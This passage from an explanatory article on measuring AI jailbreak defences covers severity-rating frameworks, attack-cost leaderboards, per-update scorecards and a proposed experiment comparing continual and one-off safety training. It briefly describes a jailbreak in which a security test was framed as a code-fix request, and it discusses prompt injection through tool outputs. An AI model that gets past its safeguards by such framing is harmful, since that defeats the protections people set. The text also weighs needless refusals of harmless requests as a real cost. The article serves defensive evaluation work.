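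These losses may also last longer than planned. A breach can set off an urgent investigation, but many users whom the model wrongly refuses will leave without complaining. If nobody notices for 60 days, even the smaller loss comes to about 60,000 refusals, without preventing any more breaches.

Anthropic had to weigh a similar trade-off in 2026 with Claude Fable 5. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found it could get past the model's safeguards by presenting a security-testing exercise as a request to fix code. The US government restricted exports of the model, which was unavailable for three weeks, so its benign compliance rate was effectively zero during that time.

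The model returned with stricter filters. Anthropic said it sets these classifiers to block some requests it would prefer to allow, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers still block a large fraction of requests that help defenders more often than attackers, such as requests to look for weaknesses that other tools can already find. Anthropic changed the filters rather than the model's weights, but a developer retraining a model must also decide how many acceptable requests to refuse in order to stop more harmful ones.

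Whether the wider margin was worth its drawbacks depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that it was minor, because weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. The government evidently disagreed, and the two sides had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

### How much one breach matters

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed such a scale in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

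| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gains nothing that existing models or tools don't already offer | The model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one specific action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
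| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a great deal of money, special access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two scores measure how likely people are to use it. The four scores together give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the rating. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic may give them no new capability, because criminals already sell that service.

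A score of zero means that ordinary security practice and the platform's own policies should deal with a jailbreak, not that it is harmless. The Forum invited comments on this first version until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it in the meantime. Kumari notes in *Explained* that the framework ranks cyber jailbreaks, so it doesn't cover a model that helps with a chemical weapon or a tutor that gives away an answer.

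Anthropic had published a similar draft in July. It has five levels, from informational to critical, and each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. The scores set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower.

Such a scale could help a developer decide whether to rush. Suppose a breach at the low level is as bad as two needless refusals and each higher level is five times worse, so that breaches at the four levels equal 2, 10, 50 and 250 needless refusals. The rushed fix that caused ten needless refusals per breach prevented would be a mistake for a low-level jailbreak, break even at medium and be worthwhile at high or critical. If it caused 100 per breach prevented, only a critical jailbreak would justify it. Neither framework supplies these values, so the operator has to choose them.

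A jailbreak's rating can change even when the model's weights don't. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings can also rise, since a technique that took months to find can go from the lowest discovery score to the highest on the day somebody posts it. Developers should therefore periodically re-rate jailbreaks they haven't fixed.

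Both frameworks rate the technique, but the damage also depends on where people use it. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that a company should judge an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data or actions the system took automatically.

### A scorecard for each update

A developer could report six measures after every update. The last column gives what Fallah and colleagues reported for CLaaS with SDPO, their best training method:

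| Measure | What to report | CLaaS |
|---|---|---|
| Success against new attacks | Attack success rate within a stated number of attempts, by attackers working on the new version | 38.8% within three attempts, on scenarios not yet used in training |
| Retention of old defences | The fall from the best earlier score, using old attackers as well as stored messages | 4.2 percentage points |
| Benign compliance rate | Separate figures for ordinary requests and look-alikes | Not measured |
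| Time from discovery to fix | Hours from the first known success to the release of a tested version | Not measured |
| Examples needed per fix | Attacks needed to bring the success rate below a stated level | Tested after every 20 scenarios, with no target level |
| Capability loss | Change since release on tests unrelated to attacks | Not measured |

The 38.8% comes from the forward-transfer results, where the defence success rate was 61.2% on scenarios the defender hadn't reached. That is about 34 percentage points above the unadapted model's overall rate. The 14-point gap between 61.2% and the final 75.2% could come from the extra training or from familiarity with the rules, and we can't tell from these averages which mattered more.

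**New attacks.** Ordinary safety tests can't substitute for testing a model with attacks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them did worse under jailbreak attack than on their usual safety rating.

Published attack success rates also allow different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse in one attempt. For prompt injection, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's rates within 15 attacks, which run from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% for chemical misuse is therefore not directly comparable with Argon's 2.3% for prompt injection, because Neon's figure allows the attacker only one attempt.

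A developer could also report what a successful attack costs. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

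Several advocates of updating a defence say the aim is to make attacks too expensive, so the cost of an attack is a useful measure for continual training. An update that raises that cost from $58 to $70 has achieved little, even if it stops every copy of the latest attack. But FAR.AI's figures measure the cost of searching known techniques, so they are less informative about an attacker who invents a new one.

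**Time to fix** should be measured from when somebody first learns of a successful attack, even if that person works outside the company. Otherwise a developer could improve its figures by taking longer to accept reports. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave and his co-authors complain that AI companies dispute how serious a reported jailbreak is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee a fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies.

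Training takes up only part of this time. CLaaS could produce a new version from 20 scenarios within half an hour, but the developer would still have to confirm that the attack is real, generate look-alikes and run the tests.

The number of attack examples needed for each fix matters most when an attack is rare or each example is a serious breach. Peng and colleagues' filter could learn from a single example, while Sangfor's process starts only after 30 have been collected. The count should include only attacks the developer had to collect, with generated variants listed separately.

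Tests for capability loss should cover what customers use the model for. A tutoring model may get worse at explaining fractions even if its general knowledge scores stay the same.

### The experiment that the claim needs

The three-copy experiment suggested for CLaaS would test whether a longer single run can match continual training. Fallah and colleagues say it cannot. A fuller version would also compare training on a fixed list with training against a live attacker, and occasional updates with constant ones.

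Researchers could start with four copies of one model. Each copy gets the same initial collection of attacks and harmless requests, the same verifier, 20,000 graded training conversations and the same total computing time. That total includes the time used by any attacker in training, since searching for attacks can take more computation than training on them.

| Copy | Training before release | Training during 12 simulated weeks |
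|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 20,000 conversations, with attacks prepared in advance | None |
| Live attacker | 20,000 conversations, with attacks written against the current version | None |
| Periodic retraining | 10,000 conversations with a live attacker | 10,000 more, in rounds after weeks 3, 6 and 9 |
| Continual training | 10,000 conversations with a live attacker | 10,000 more, in small updates every day |

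The two updating copies start with half as much training, so they will probably be weaker at release. The comparison is fair because the developer is choosing whether to use the whole training budget now or save some for attacks that haven't appeared yet.

The test attackers should come from different model families than the training attackers. Each copy should have its own group of attackers who attack it directly, remember what worked in earlier scenarios and share it within their group. From week 6, some attackers should also use a kind of attack that no copy was exposed to before release, such as instructions hidden in tool outputs.

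Every attacker gets 30 attempts per scenario. A control group gets the same number but no feedback and no memory, so its members repeat or vary their attacks blindly. If $A(t)$ is the attack success rate of the adaptive group in week $t$ and $B(t)$ that of the control group, then

$$G(t)=A(t)-B(t)$$

is what attackers gain by learning. If $A(t)$ and $B(t)$ are both high and close together, persistence explains the breaches. If $G(t)$ grows against the frozen copies but not against the updating ones, updates are taking away what attackers have learned.

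Each week, the researchers also send every copy the same new set of harmless requests, half of which resemble that week's attacks. They retest old attacks and general abilities every week too.

The test needs many more scenarios than the 100 in CLaaS. The researchers need nearly 700 scenarios per copy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% attack success rate from a 15% one. Detecting a rise in needless refusals from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 harmless requests per copy, though these are easier to run because they don't need an attacker. The researchers should repeat the experiment several times, since results from the same training method can vary widely. In CLaaS, the final rate for REINFORCE++ had a margin of 8.5 points either way over nine trials. The researchers should also choose each method's settings using scenarios kept out of the test.

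Different results would support different conclusions:

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Attacks on both frozen copies succeed more often each week, while the continual copy holds steady | The claim is right for these attackers and this budget |
| The live-attacker copy resists as well as the continual copy | One round can be enough, and "cannot" is too strong |
| Periodic retraining does as well as continual training | The weights need updates, but not every day |
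| Attacks on all four copies succeed more often each week | Attackers adapt faster than any of these methods |

These comparisons are fair only if the copies answer about the same share of harmless requests. If the continual copy stops 5% more attacks but refuses twice as many harmless requests that resemble attacks, it may only have become more cautious. To check, the researchers could add a stricter system prompt to the live-attacker copy so that it refuses just as many of those requests, then run the attacks again. If its attack success rate falls to match the continual copy's, the daily updates gave no more protection than the stricter prompt.
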